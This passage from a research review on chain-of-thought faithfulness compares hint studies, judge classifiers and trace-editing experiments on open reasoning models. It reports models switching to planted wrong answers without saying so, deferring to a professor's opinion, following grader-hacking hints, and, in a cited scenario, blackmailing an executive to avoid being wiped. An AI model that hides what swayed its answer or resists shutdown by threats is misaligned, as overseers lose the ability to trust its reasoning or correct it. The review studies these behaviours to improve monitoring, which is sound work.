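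That is far above the 59% that R1 scored on the professor hint, and the difficulty of the questions probably accounts for much of the difference. Without a hint, R1 solved 444 of the 445 puzzles. In its traces, it normally worked out the correct order first and then had to deal with a note that contradicted it. In one example, R1 found that the correct bird was the raven, option B, described the conflict with the developer's note, and answered A anyway. When a model has no firm answer of its own, a hint can sway it without creating a contradiction to explain. This may happen on many of the MMLU questions where the professor hint changes the answer.

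R1 mentioned the strong helpful hint on two of 146 puzzles, but it rechecked its work on about 25 fewer puzzles than it did without the hint. Cornish and Rogers counted a trace as rechecking if it used phrases such as "double-check" or tried alternative arrangements. The drop in rechecking was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while the smaller changes with weak hints were not.

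R1 may have solved these puzzles without using the hint, in which case not mentioning it would be faithful. Cornish and Rogers reply that even then, a faithful trace should report that the model ignored the hint, because ignoring it is also a choice. That standard is demanding, since a prompt contains many things that a model does not use. The rechecking is better evidence, because it shows that the note changed what R1 wrote even when R1 never mentioned the note. It doesn't show that the answer depended on the note, and Cornish and Rogers caution that they could observe only whether R1 claimed to recheck, not whether it did.

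The researchers ran the model on their own hardware, so a hosting company could not have added hidden instructions. They don't give the model's size, but the hardware limits they describe suggest a distilled or heavily compressed version, because the full R1 needs far more memory than most laboratories have. They also limited the prompt and response to 4,096 tokens in total, which some reasoning traces could exceed.

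### Twelve models and six hints

Young's March 2026 study is much larger. It tested 12 models on 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. All six hints for a question pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer.

| Hint | What the model sees | Switched answers | Acknowledgment rate |
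|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical information | An answer from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| Grader hacking | The letter that an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Metadata | Tags that contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Sycophancy | The opinion of a Stanford professor in the subject | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
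| Visual pattern | The hinted option in first place, with no added text | 186 | not scored |

The overall acknowledgment rate of 69.7% is based on the 10,276 switched answers in the first five rows. The two hints about cheating supplied 59% of those answers, and weighting all five hints equally would lower the rate to about 63%.

Models were least likely to acknowledge social pressure and most likely to acknowledge rule-breaking, although Young had expected the lowest rates for subtler hints, such as metadata. Young suggests that safety training encourages models to point out ethical problems, and that admitting deference might conflict with training to reason independently. The wording of the unethical hint could also explain some of the difference, because it told the model outright to use the information, and an instruction like that is difficult to follow without discussing it.

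The professor hint had the highest rate in Chua and Evans's study but the second lowest in Young's. These results are compatible because the studies compared it with different hints. Chua and Evans used patterns of squares and inserted answers, which a model can easily follow without comment, while Young used very obvious hints. So a claim such as "models tend to hide deference to experts" depends on which other hints are in the experiment.

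Young ran each question once per condition, so the study does not measure random switching directly. The visual-pattern hint gives a rough idea of how common it is. It moved 186 of 5,976 answers (3.1%) to the hinted option, some presumably by chance and others because the new order affected the model. If every other hint had 186 silent random switches among its cases, the corrected rate would be about 50% instead of 35.5% for consistency, and 84% instead of 79.4% for unethical information. The order of the hints would stay the same, but much of the gap between the highest and lowest rates would disappear. A few repeated runs without hints would have shown how large the correction should be.

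The models differed as much as the hints did:

| Model | Acknowledgment rate | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 73.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 86.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 72.4% |
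| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 67.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 79.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 71.8% |

These rates are based on Claude Sonnet 4's judgments, and Young's other scoring method gave noticeably different ones. The lowest rate belongs to Seed-1.6-Flash, whose parameter count is undisclosed and which may not have public weights. Without it, the lowest rate among open models would be QwQ-32B's 56.3%.

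A single rate per model hides large differences between hints. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint in 96.4% of switched answers and the professor hint in 24.2%. GPT-OSS-120B, second in the table, acknowledged the consistency hint only 16.7% of the time. Someone choosing a model for easily monitored reasoning would need to know which influences matter for the job.

Young fitted a line through the acknowledgment rates and the logarithm of the models' active parameter counts and got an R² of 0.07, meaning that size accounted for only about 7% of the variation. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the two highest rates, although GPT-OSS-120B uses about 5 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale uses 37 billion. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are the same size, but their rates differ by almost 25 points. Size may still matter within a family, since the larger of the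 two OLMo models scored 24 points higher than the smaller one.

Young concludes that training method and model family predict acknowledgment better than size. Training is a plausible explanation, but the study can't establish it because six of the nine families have only one model in the sample, and the models differ in data, training and size all at once. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models did better than the older ones. Young takes this as a sign that refinements in training help, but the trend is based on two pairs of models.

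Accuracy without hints predicts acknowledgment rates better than size does, with an R² of about 0.47 between the two columns of the table. More capable models might be better at describing what influences them. Alternatively, weaker models may be unsure of more answers and so switch at random more often, which would lower their acknowledgment rates without making their traces less faithful. Each model's score is also based on a different set of questions, because the models switched on different questions and at very different rates. On average, hints changed 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers and 20.2% of MiniMax-M2.5's.

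Young tested hosted copies of the models, which adds further uncertainty. Hosting companies can compress a model's weights to save memory, add their own instructions to the prompt or update the model without changing its name. Someone who downloaded R1's weights and repeated the experiment might not get 74.8%. Researchers can avoid this problem by running open models themselves, but only if they have the hardware.

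### Influences that need no written reasoning

All three studies planted hints in multiple-choice questions. This makes a switched answer easy to detect, but people rarely give a model four options and a tag containing the answer key. Chua and Evans suggest decisions about housing or medical treatment as more realistic tests. They also warn that their results concern one planted influence at a time and do not imply that reasoning models are highly faithful in absolute terms.

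The hints are also very simple. METR gave models three standard ones (a professor's opinion, metadata tags and a grading function) without the original question, and asked for the indicated answer immediately. The models got it right at least 99% of the time, so they evidently don't need to write anything about such a hint in the trace to use it.

METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty to see what happens when a hint does require written reasoning. In one, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser by email, and the model has to solve it and add four. The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The model had failed each one in ten out of ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR tested two Claude models and the open-weight Qwen3-235B. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, it found only three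 in which the trace plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

This is strong evidence that models write down work they can't do without writing, though METR's standard was more lenient than the one in the hint studies. A trace passed if it contained the arithmetic from the clue, even if it gave a false account of where the numbers came from. When METR judged traces only on whether they mentioned the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. METR also had to push the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise tended to ignore them.

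METR expects the same division in practice. Considering an applicant's sex when screening a résumé, or agreeing with a user to please them, requires no written steps and could easily be missing from a trace. Planning elaborate sabotage probably does require them. If that is right, a low acknowledgment rate is a reason to worry that traces omit biases and flattery, but much weaker evidence about whether a trace would reveal a complicated plan.

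A trace that omits the hint may also be merely incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short text has to leave out much of the computation, and that hint tests wrongly count some of these omissions as unfaithfulness. In Llama 3 and Gemma 3, which are not reasoning models, they found that allowing more tokens greatly increased mentions of the hint, up to 90% in some settings. Young found no consistent relation between trace length and acknowledgment across reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, acknowledged hints much more often than OLMo-3-7B-Think, although its median trace was only a quarter as long, at 951 tokens. But comparing different models doesn't show what one model would do with more tokens. Whether the trace is unfaithful or just incomplete, an omitted hint is a problem for a reader who relies on it to find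 out why a model gave its answer.

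## Why the same model gets different faithfulness scores

On hint tests, DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 39% in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), 59% in Chua and Evans's study and 74.8% in Young's. The studies used different hints, judges and definitions of an acknowledgment, and possibly different versions of R1. Because several things differed at once, nobody can say how much of the 36-point gap each one explains, although Young has measured the effect of the judge separately.

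### Different hints and different copies of R1

The 59% is R1's rate for the professor hint alone, while the other two scores pool several types of hint. A plain average over all seven of Chua and Evans's hints would be about 24%, well below Anthropic's figure.

Young took the hint types from Anthropic's study but worded the hints more explicitly. For instance, Anthropic's hint about an automated grader was a piece of Python code, while Young's was an English sentence explaining that the grader looks for a particular letter. Young suggests that models notice and mention explicit hints more easily, which would raise the faithfulness score.

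A model's faithfulness score also depends on where the hint appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* gave 15 open models the same text about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or as the output of a tool. Among answers that followed the preference, it measured the share of traces that stated a decision to do so. This share was lower for tool outputs on every model, by between 8 and 77 percentage points.

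The studies may also have tested different versions of R1. Young used a hosted copy in early 2026, after the release of R1-0528, and lists a possible update to the model as one reason for the higher score.

### Three classifiers on the same traces

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, held everything fixed except the classifier. Young took the 10,276 switched answers from the twelve-model study and scored every trace in three ways:

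- Keywords. A trace passes if it matches one of 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what the professor said.
- Pipeline. A trace that matches a pattern passes immediately. Three language models vote on the others, after reading at most 4,000 characters of the trace.
- Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 judges every trace and answers yes or no.

The three classifiers gave overall acknowledgment rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. For R1, the rates were 91.6%, 94.8% and 74.8%, so the choice of classifier alone changed its score by up to 20 points. The overall keyword figure is uncertain because Young's breakdown by model averages 74.4%, but the breakdown by hint averages about 82%. The other two overall figures are consistent across both breakdowns.

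Young compared the pipeline with Sonnet using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of traces on which the two classifiers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes a trace. On the professor hint, they agreed on 56.5% of traces. The pipeline passed 97.3% of these traces and Sonnet passed 53.9%, so they would agree by chance on 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461, or 53.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

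| Hint | Pipeline rate | Sonnet rate | Only pipeline passed | Only Sonnet passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (professor) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader hacking | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

This table undermines one of the main findings of *Lie to Me*, that models are least open about social pressure. That finding relies on Sonnet's verdicts, but in the pipeline's results, models acknowledged the professor hint more often than any other.

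### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

The pipeline and Sonnet disagree about the professor hint mostly on traces that mention the hint without saying it influenced the answer. Suppose a trace mentions that the professor favors Saturn, works through the rotation periods and concludes that the answer it reaches is also Saturn. The pipeline passes the trace because the keywords match. Sonnet fails it because its instructions were to pass a trace only if the answer depended on the hint, and this trace presents its answer as independent.

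The three models in the pipeline had the same instructions as Sonnet, but they rarely judged traces with the professor hint because the keyword check had already passed nearly all of them. The gap therefore comes mostly from a difference between two definitions, not from some language models being more lenient than others.

For most purposes the stricter definition seems better. An overseer who has the prompt already knows about the professor and needs to learn from the trace whether the professor's opinion affected the answer. If the model answers Jupiter without the hint, a trace that presents Saturn as an independent conclusion is probably misleading about the professor's influence. A bare mention is more useful when the overseer can't see everything the model has read.

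Sonnet wasn't always stricter in practice. In one of Young's examples, a trace said that an answer fitted the "expected format", and Sonnet accepted this vague phrase as an implicit reference to the metadata tags. Such lenient readings help explain why metadata is the only hint for which Sonnet gave the higher rate.

Definitions vary even more in other papers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) used a keyword list that includes "note that" and "I see that", so a trace containing "Note that Saturn is a gas giant" would count as acknowledging a hint. The judge prompt in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) requires only awareness of the hint, whether or not the model followed it. Chua and Evans were much stricter and required the trace to suggest that the model would have chosen differently without the hint.

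The choice of classifier can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve in the pipeline's ranking and seventh in Sonnet's, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

Rankings of models change less when two judges apply the same definition. The study of preference cues gave identical instructions to two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. Luna gave every model a higher rate than Haiku did, but the rank correlation was 0.85 and the main comparisons were the same with both judges. Chua and Evans also found that rewording their judge's prompt shifted all models' rates by similar amounts. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing percentages from two different studies.

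None of this establishes which classifier is right, since Young had no human labels. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used human labels for a sample of 500 explanations that models gave of their own answers. The three annotators agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.89, and the judge model matched their majority verdict 93.6% of the time.

When acknowledgments are rare, a judge can have high accuracy and still miss most of them. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, gpt-oss-20b, against 100 traces that they had labeled by hand. It was right on 80, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, which implies that it found 5 of 16 real acknowledgments and reported 9 that weren't there. A judge that always answered "no" would have been right on 84. GPT-4o, the judge that Chua and Evans used, was right on 87 of the same traces and reported only one acknowledgment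 that wasn't there, but it also missed most of the real ones.

### Is a silent trace unfaithful or only incomplete?

Even a perfect judge would establish only whether a trace acknowledges the hint. Zaman and Srivastava object to the next inference, from a missing acknowledgment to an unfaithful trace. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A trace compresses a computation spread across the whole network, so it has to leave things out.
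2. A trace can therefore omit a factor even though everything it does contain reflects the computation. Such a trace is incomplete but not unfaithful.
3. The hint test looks for one factor that the experimenter chose. It fails a trace for omitting that factor, however well the rest of the trace matches the computation.
4. So failing the hint test does not show that a trace is unfaithful.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the third fairly describes the test. The second is the main point of dispute, because it treats the omission of a decisive factor like any other omission. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) rejects this. It requires that a trace carry the information behind the answer and help cause the answer, and that the prompt not influence the answer by a route that bypasses the trace. Its standard example of such a bypass is a hint that changes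 the answer but that the trace doesn't mention.

Compression also seems a weak explanation for leaving out one sentence about the professor, but Zaman and Srivastava don't rely only on the compression argument. They also ran two other faithfulness tests on traces that had failed the hint test.

The filler-token test replaces the whole trace with three dots and has the model answer again. If the answer changes, the trace contributed to the original answer and counts as faithful. Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on three small instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B), on Llama-3.3-70B and on one reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B. The table compares Qwen-3-32B with Llama-3.2-3B on two sets of questions. Each cell shows how many traces passed, out of the usable ones that had failed the hint test.

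| Hint | Qwen-3-32B, OpenbookQA | Qwen-3-32B, StrategyQA | Llama-3.2-3B, OpenbookQA | Llama-3.2-3B, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 31 of 55 | 13 of 110 | 16 of 54 | 12 of 68 |
| Metadata | 36 of 146 | 0 of 160 | 13 of 36 | 22 of 57 |
| Black squares | 47 of 65 | 24 of 51 | 21 of 39 | 23 of 78 |

The reasoning model's results range from 0% to 72%, so the test supports the objection in some settings but not others. When the hint was a metadata tag, which gives the answer away directly, the model usually kept its answer after the trace was removed. With squares, a subtler hint, the answer often depended on the trace.

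Passing this test shows that a trace affected the answer, but not that it includes the real reason for the answer. Some of the hinted traces in the study contain false steps or stretched interpretations that lead to the suggested answer. In one, the model treated an electrical path as a physical path that has to stay clear. Deleting a bad argument like that could well change the answer, so the trace could pass even though a reader wouldn't learn from it that the hint had prompted the argument.

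The unlearning test changes the model's weights. For each step of a trace, researchers fine-tune the model to make it less likely to write that step, while trying to preserve its other behavior. They then ask the model the question again without a trace. If unlearning any single step changes the answer, the whole trace counts as faithful. The test applies only to questions where the model gives the same answer with and without its trace.

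Zaman and Srivastava ran this test only on the three small instruction-tuned models, so it provides no evidence about reasoning models. Llama-3.2-3B passed on more than half of the usable traces in every setting, including 32 of 34 with the professor hint on OpenbookQA. Gemma-3-4B passed on only 25 of 191 in that same setting.

The any-step rule is lenient. When Zaman and Srivastava tuned the method for Gemma, they allowed it to change up to 5% of answers to unrelated questions. If each removal had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a ten-step trace would pass by accident about 40% of the time. That rate would be higher for the long traces typical of reasoning models.

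They also estimated how much of a hint's effect passes through the text of the trace, and found that traces with no mention of the hint often carry part of it. All of this supports their conclusion that not mentioning the hint doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful, though they don't claim that such traces are faithful overall.

### Counting mentions over many attempts

Zaman and Srivastava also tested the idea of incompleteness more directly. If a model leaves out the hint only because it has to select, they reasoned, then it should mention the hint in some other attempt at the same question. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability of finding at least one acknowledgment in $k$ attempts that switched to the hinted answer:

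$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sampled attempts that switched, and $c$ is the number of those that acknowledge the hint. Suppose 2 of 10 switched attempts mention the professor. One attempt drawn at random has a 20% chance of mentioning the professor. There are 210 ways to choose four attempts, and 70 of them include no mention, so the chance of at least one mention in four draws is 1 − 70/210, or 67%. The "larger inference-time budget" in their paper therefore refers to more traces per question, not longer ones.

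The study sampled 128 attempts per question. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% at 16 attempts, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square hints, the small models' curves stayed almost flat. By the study's own logic, incompleteness alone doesn't seem to explain why these models fail to mention those hints. Qwen-3-32B's curves rose for all three hints, though less for metadata and black squares than for the professor.

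However, an overseer normally sees only one trace, so the relevant number is arguably faithful@1, the ordinary acknowledgment rate. In the example, someone who reads one trace still misses the professor's influence 80% of the time. The overseer also doesn't know what the model would have answered without the hint. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) applies this restriction by giving the monitor only the output from the hinted run.

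Zaman and Srivastava consider a related worry, that using the measure amounts to cherry-picking the occasional faithful trace. They answer that random faithfulness would make the curves rise in a similar way for every hint. That doesn't follow, because the shape of a curve depends heavily on its starting value. If a model mentions one hint in 5% of attempts and another in 0.1%, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 32 attempts is 81% for the first and 3% for the second, so the second curve would look flat.

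The judge also wrongly reported an acknowledgment in about 11% of silent traces in the hand-labeled sample. If errors were independent at that rate, 16 silent traces would produce at least one false acknowledgment 84% of the time. The flat curves show that the judge can't have been this unreliable on every hint, but errors may account for part of the steep rise with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests on traces that contained no hint words, and the results held, but they report no such check for faithful@k.

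Faithful@k can show that a model is able to write an acknowledgment, which matters to developers who want to train for it. It doesn't make any single trace that lacks one more informative.

### What a comparable study would have to report

Young recommends publishing the classifier's full prompt, applying at least two classifiers to the same traces, and giving a range instead of a single number. R1's result would then be reported as "74.8% to 94.8%, depending on the classifier". Studies should also include a sample with human labels and report the judge's precision and recall on it, as well as its accuracy. Publishing the traces, as Young did, lets others apply their own definition of faithfulness.

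A comparable study would also report the exact wording and position of each hint, with the faithfulness rate and number of switched answers for each. It would list the sampling settings and either the weights downloaded or the hosting service and dates of use.

Controls for guessing matter just as much. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) measured how often each model picked the hinted option without a hint and subtracted that rate. They also kept only questions the model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter roughly halved how often the model followed complex hints but hardly changed how often it followed simple ones. Without such a filter, a study may partly measure what models do when they don't know the answer.

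Finally, readers need to know what a score is evidence for. Li and colleagues propose attaching a "licensing statement" to every claim about a trace, giving the property claimed, the material examined, and whether each link between the model's computation, the trace, the answer and the monitor is supported, unsupported or assumed. They apply this to their own expert-endorsement experiment by imagining a university that uses the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation as a tutor. Their evidence would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the traces as an account of how the tutor reached its answers.

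## Experiments that cut, move or resample the trace

To find out whether a model's answer depends on its trace, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Hint tests instead change the question and leave the trace as the model wrote it.

Researchers who cut, move or resample parts of a trace need the raw text and a way to put an edited version back between the think tags. Those outside the lab that built the model usually have both only if its weights are open. A model keeps no record of which words it generated, so continuing from an exact copy of its own unfinished trace is equivalent to continuing without a break. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* excluded closed models because their traces are inaccessible.

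That study planted thoughts in the traces of R1 and two Qwen3 models. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models nearly always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a resolution to leave him out, on the grounds that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Across 50 questions of this kind, R1 included the expected item in 99.7% of its normal answers and 43.6% of its answers after a planted thought. For Qwen3-235B, the rate fell to 7.1% after a planted thought. Text in the trace can therefore control the answer. But a resolution to leave something out is practically an instruction, and the steps a model writes unprompted may affect the answer much less.

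### Early answers, altered steps and continuations

The simplest test forces an early answer. Researchers stop the trace after some sentence, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the model's answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied this test 100 times after each sentence of 20 traces in which the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation worked on hard mathematics problems, and found that the answers shifted most after calculations.

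But forced answers understate the importance of planning. In the planet example, a decision to compare rotation periods wouldn't change an answer forced at that point, because the trace doesn't contain any figures yet, even though the decision leads to the figures that appear later. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also used resampling. They had the model continue to the end 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it, keeping only those in the second group that began with a different idea. By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations.

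Another test corrupts a step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in a step, forced an answer immediately afterwards, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well, then averaged the sizes of the two changes:

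$$\text{TTS}(s) = \frac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

TTS stands for "true-thinking score". The second condition matters for steps that repeat or check earlier work. If a trace gives Jupiter's rotation period twice, corrupting one mention may have no effect while the other is intact.

Most steps scored very low. When the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation solved AIME problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3. On MATH, an easier set of competition problems, about 35% of Kimi K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less, so corrupting them moved the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point on average. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. In support of this, NVIDIA's Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was deleted. But the scores rely on forced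 answers, so a plan that led to all the later steps could still look decorative.

Researchers can also alter a trace and let the model go on reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tests seven kinds of edit on nine open models, including QwQ-32B and four R1 distillations. The edits included paraphrasing the trace and inserting false facts, random characters or passages from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered and gave the right answer in most continuations, although early edits did more damage and some edits more than tripled the length of the trace. Paraphrasing, which kept the content but removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", lowered accuracy.

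Recovery from a false step doesn't show that the trace has no effect on the answer. The question was still in the prompt, and von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so the models could often redo the work. A model that writes "wait, that's wrong" has also evidently used the false step, even if only to reject it.

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted steps that misstated the answer options, for instance by moving each option to the next letter. A model passed if it explicitly corrected the error and kept its conclusion, or if it let the error stand and changed its conclusion to match. On graduate-level science questions, average pass rates ranged from 46% for the smallest R1 distillation to 58% for QwQ-32B. QwQ handled the relabeled options consistently in 69% of cases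 when the inserted step looked like a change of mind, but in only 40% when it looked like ordinary reasoning. So in many traces, the model left a plainly relevant error uncorrected but did not change its conclusion to match.

### Moving a trace away from its hint

A trace is one sample from the many that a model could have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that researchers have to study this whole distribution, by resampling, to learn what caused an answer. They applied this idea to the main puzzle of the hint studies: how a hint can change an answer without appearing in the trace.

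Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B the MMLU questions and professor hints from Chua and Evans's study. Every hint favored a wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

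They then deleted the hint from the prompt, gave the model the question and the first sentence of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end of the trace. Because the prompt no longer contained the hint, any pull toward the hinted answer had to come from the trace sentences.

The hinted answer became more likely as the model received more of the trace, usually gradually. In the planet example, the first sentence might state that gas giants spin fast, the next might give Saturn's rotation period, and another might rule out Earth and Mars. These statements are all true, but each makes Saturn a more likely answer, and none gives Jupiter's rotation period. The hint also seemed to make the model less likely to reconsider. Across all the traces, the token "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had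 seen a hint.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They describe a trace as a series of small decisions about which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to backtrack, with the hint slightly biasing many of them. In the rival account, post-hoc rationalization, the model settles on the hinted answer first and then writes an argument for it. Macar and colleagues accept that nudged reasoning is partly post hoc, since the hint biases the model toward arguments for one answer, but they consider it a genuine though biased reasoning process. They add that in more than 80% of cases, hints don't change the answer.

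The transplant results fit this account but don't rule out the other one. A trace written to justify an answer already chosen can also build up to it gradually, and a model given only part of that trace will shift partway toward the answer. Macar and colleagues also selected traces that ended in the wrong answer. A trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably produce a rising curve too, so the curve shows that the text biases the model toward that answer but not that the hint caused the bias. The difference in how often "Wait" appears is better evidence of the hint's effect, because it compares traces with and without hints.

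A nudged trace is unfaithful in the sense that Young tests, because a reader never learns that the professor's opinion mattered. It is more faithful in the computational sense, since its sentences help produce the answer. The nudge can be hard for an overseer to detect because every sentence may be accurate and relevant and, as Macar and colleagues point out, there may be no single lie to find.

A similar pattern appeared in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. The traces virtually never mention gender or ethnicity as an influence. But sentences that made an interview more likely tended to appear more often for Black women than for White men (a correlation of 0.25). On one résumé, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised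 the rate of positive decisions by 7.5 percentage points. Across eight résumés, the sentences in the traces statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between the two groups. This figure comes from a regression, not from resampling, so it could include sentences that merely reflected a decision the model was already likely to make.

### Does a stated motive cause the action?

*Thought Branches* also tested whether the motives that models do state cause their behavior. It used a scenario from earlier research on "agentic misalignment", in which an AI system called Alex reads company emails and learns that an executive, Kyle, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at five o'clock. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Such sentences suggest that the wish to survive caused the blackmail.

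Macar and colleagues tested R1-0528, Qwen3-235B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and NVIDIA's Llama-based Nemotron Ultra. For each model, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times at every sentence. Removing a sentence about survival, for example, doesn't necessarily remove the idea, because the model may write something similar two paragraphs later.

A sentence's resilience score is the number of rounds of resampling it takes for its idea to stop coming back. The first round resamples the trace from that sentence onward and looks for the closest match in the new text. If there is one, the next round resamples from that point. Statements about self-preservation had the lowest scores in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

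To measure a sentence's effect, they compared outcomes when the sentence was present with outcomes in continuations where the idea never returned. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability of outcome $a$ without the idea, and $Q(a)$ is its probability with the sentence present. For self-preservation, the divergence was tiny, about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, a rise in the blackmail rate from 50% to 54% would give a divergence of about 0.003 (using natural logarithms). Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

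Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are closer to rationalizations than causes. They call this a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether self-preservation occurs in these models, because their method can't detect a motive that the model represents internally but doesn't write down.

The categories also overlap, since one of the paper's examples of a planning sentence is a plan to threaten Kyle "unless he cancels the wipe", which includes the aim of avoiding the wipe. The emails about the wipe also stay in the prompt throughout. The experiment therefore shows that removing declarations about survival can have little effect on blackmail, but it doesn't show that the threat of deletion has no effect. The larger effect of planning sentences is less surprising than it looks, because a continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail is unlikely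 to end in blackmail. That selection problem doesn't explain the null result for self-preservation.

The result still matters for trace monitoring. A monitor that reports "the model blackmailed Kyle because it wanted to survive" would be quoting the trace accurately but might be wrong about the cause.

### Edits that the model would not have written

Many studies edit traces by hand or with another model. Macar and colleagues call an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write that text at that point. For an on-policy edit, they sample many possible next sentences from the model itself and keep one with the meaning they want, such as doubt about the current plan.

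The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. The sentences raised doubts, ethical concerns or alternatives that might discourage the behavior. The off-policy ones were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context, and most had almost no effect on the final decision. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behavior entirely. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences in the text immediately after them 25% to 28% of the time, compared with 11% for on-policy sentences.

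A handwritten "But wait, is this really the right approach?" may not fit what comes before it, so the model ignores it or corrects course soon afterwards. The experimenter then sees a small effect and may wrongly conclude that doubt at that point doesn't matter. Part of the difference could also come from content, since a sentence sampled in context can object to the specific plan under discussion, while a handwritten one tends to be generic.

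The pattern was different in mathematics, where the model ignored handwritten sentences in its continuation only 9% of the time and on-policy ones 32% of the time. The on-policy sentences still had a slightly larger average effect on the next few lines. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context, so the warning applies most strongly to decisions like the one about blackmail. It is still a reason to be cautious about null results from altered numbers and inserted text, including some of the low scores that Zhao and colleagues found.

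### Difficulty, size and the importance of steps

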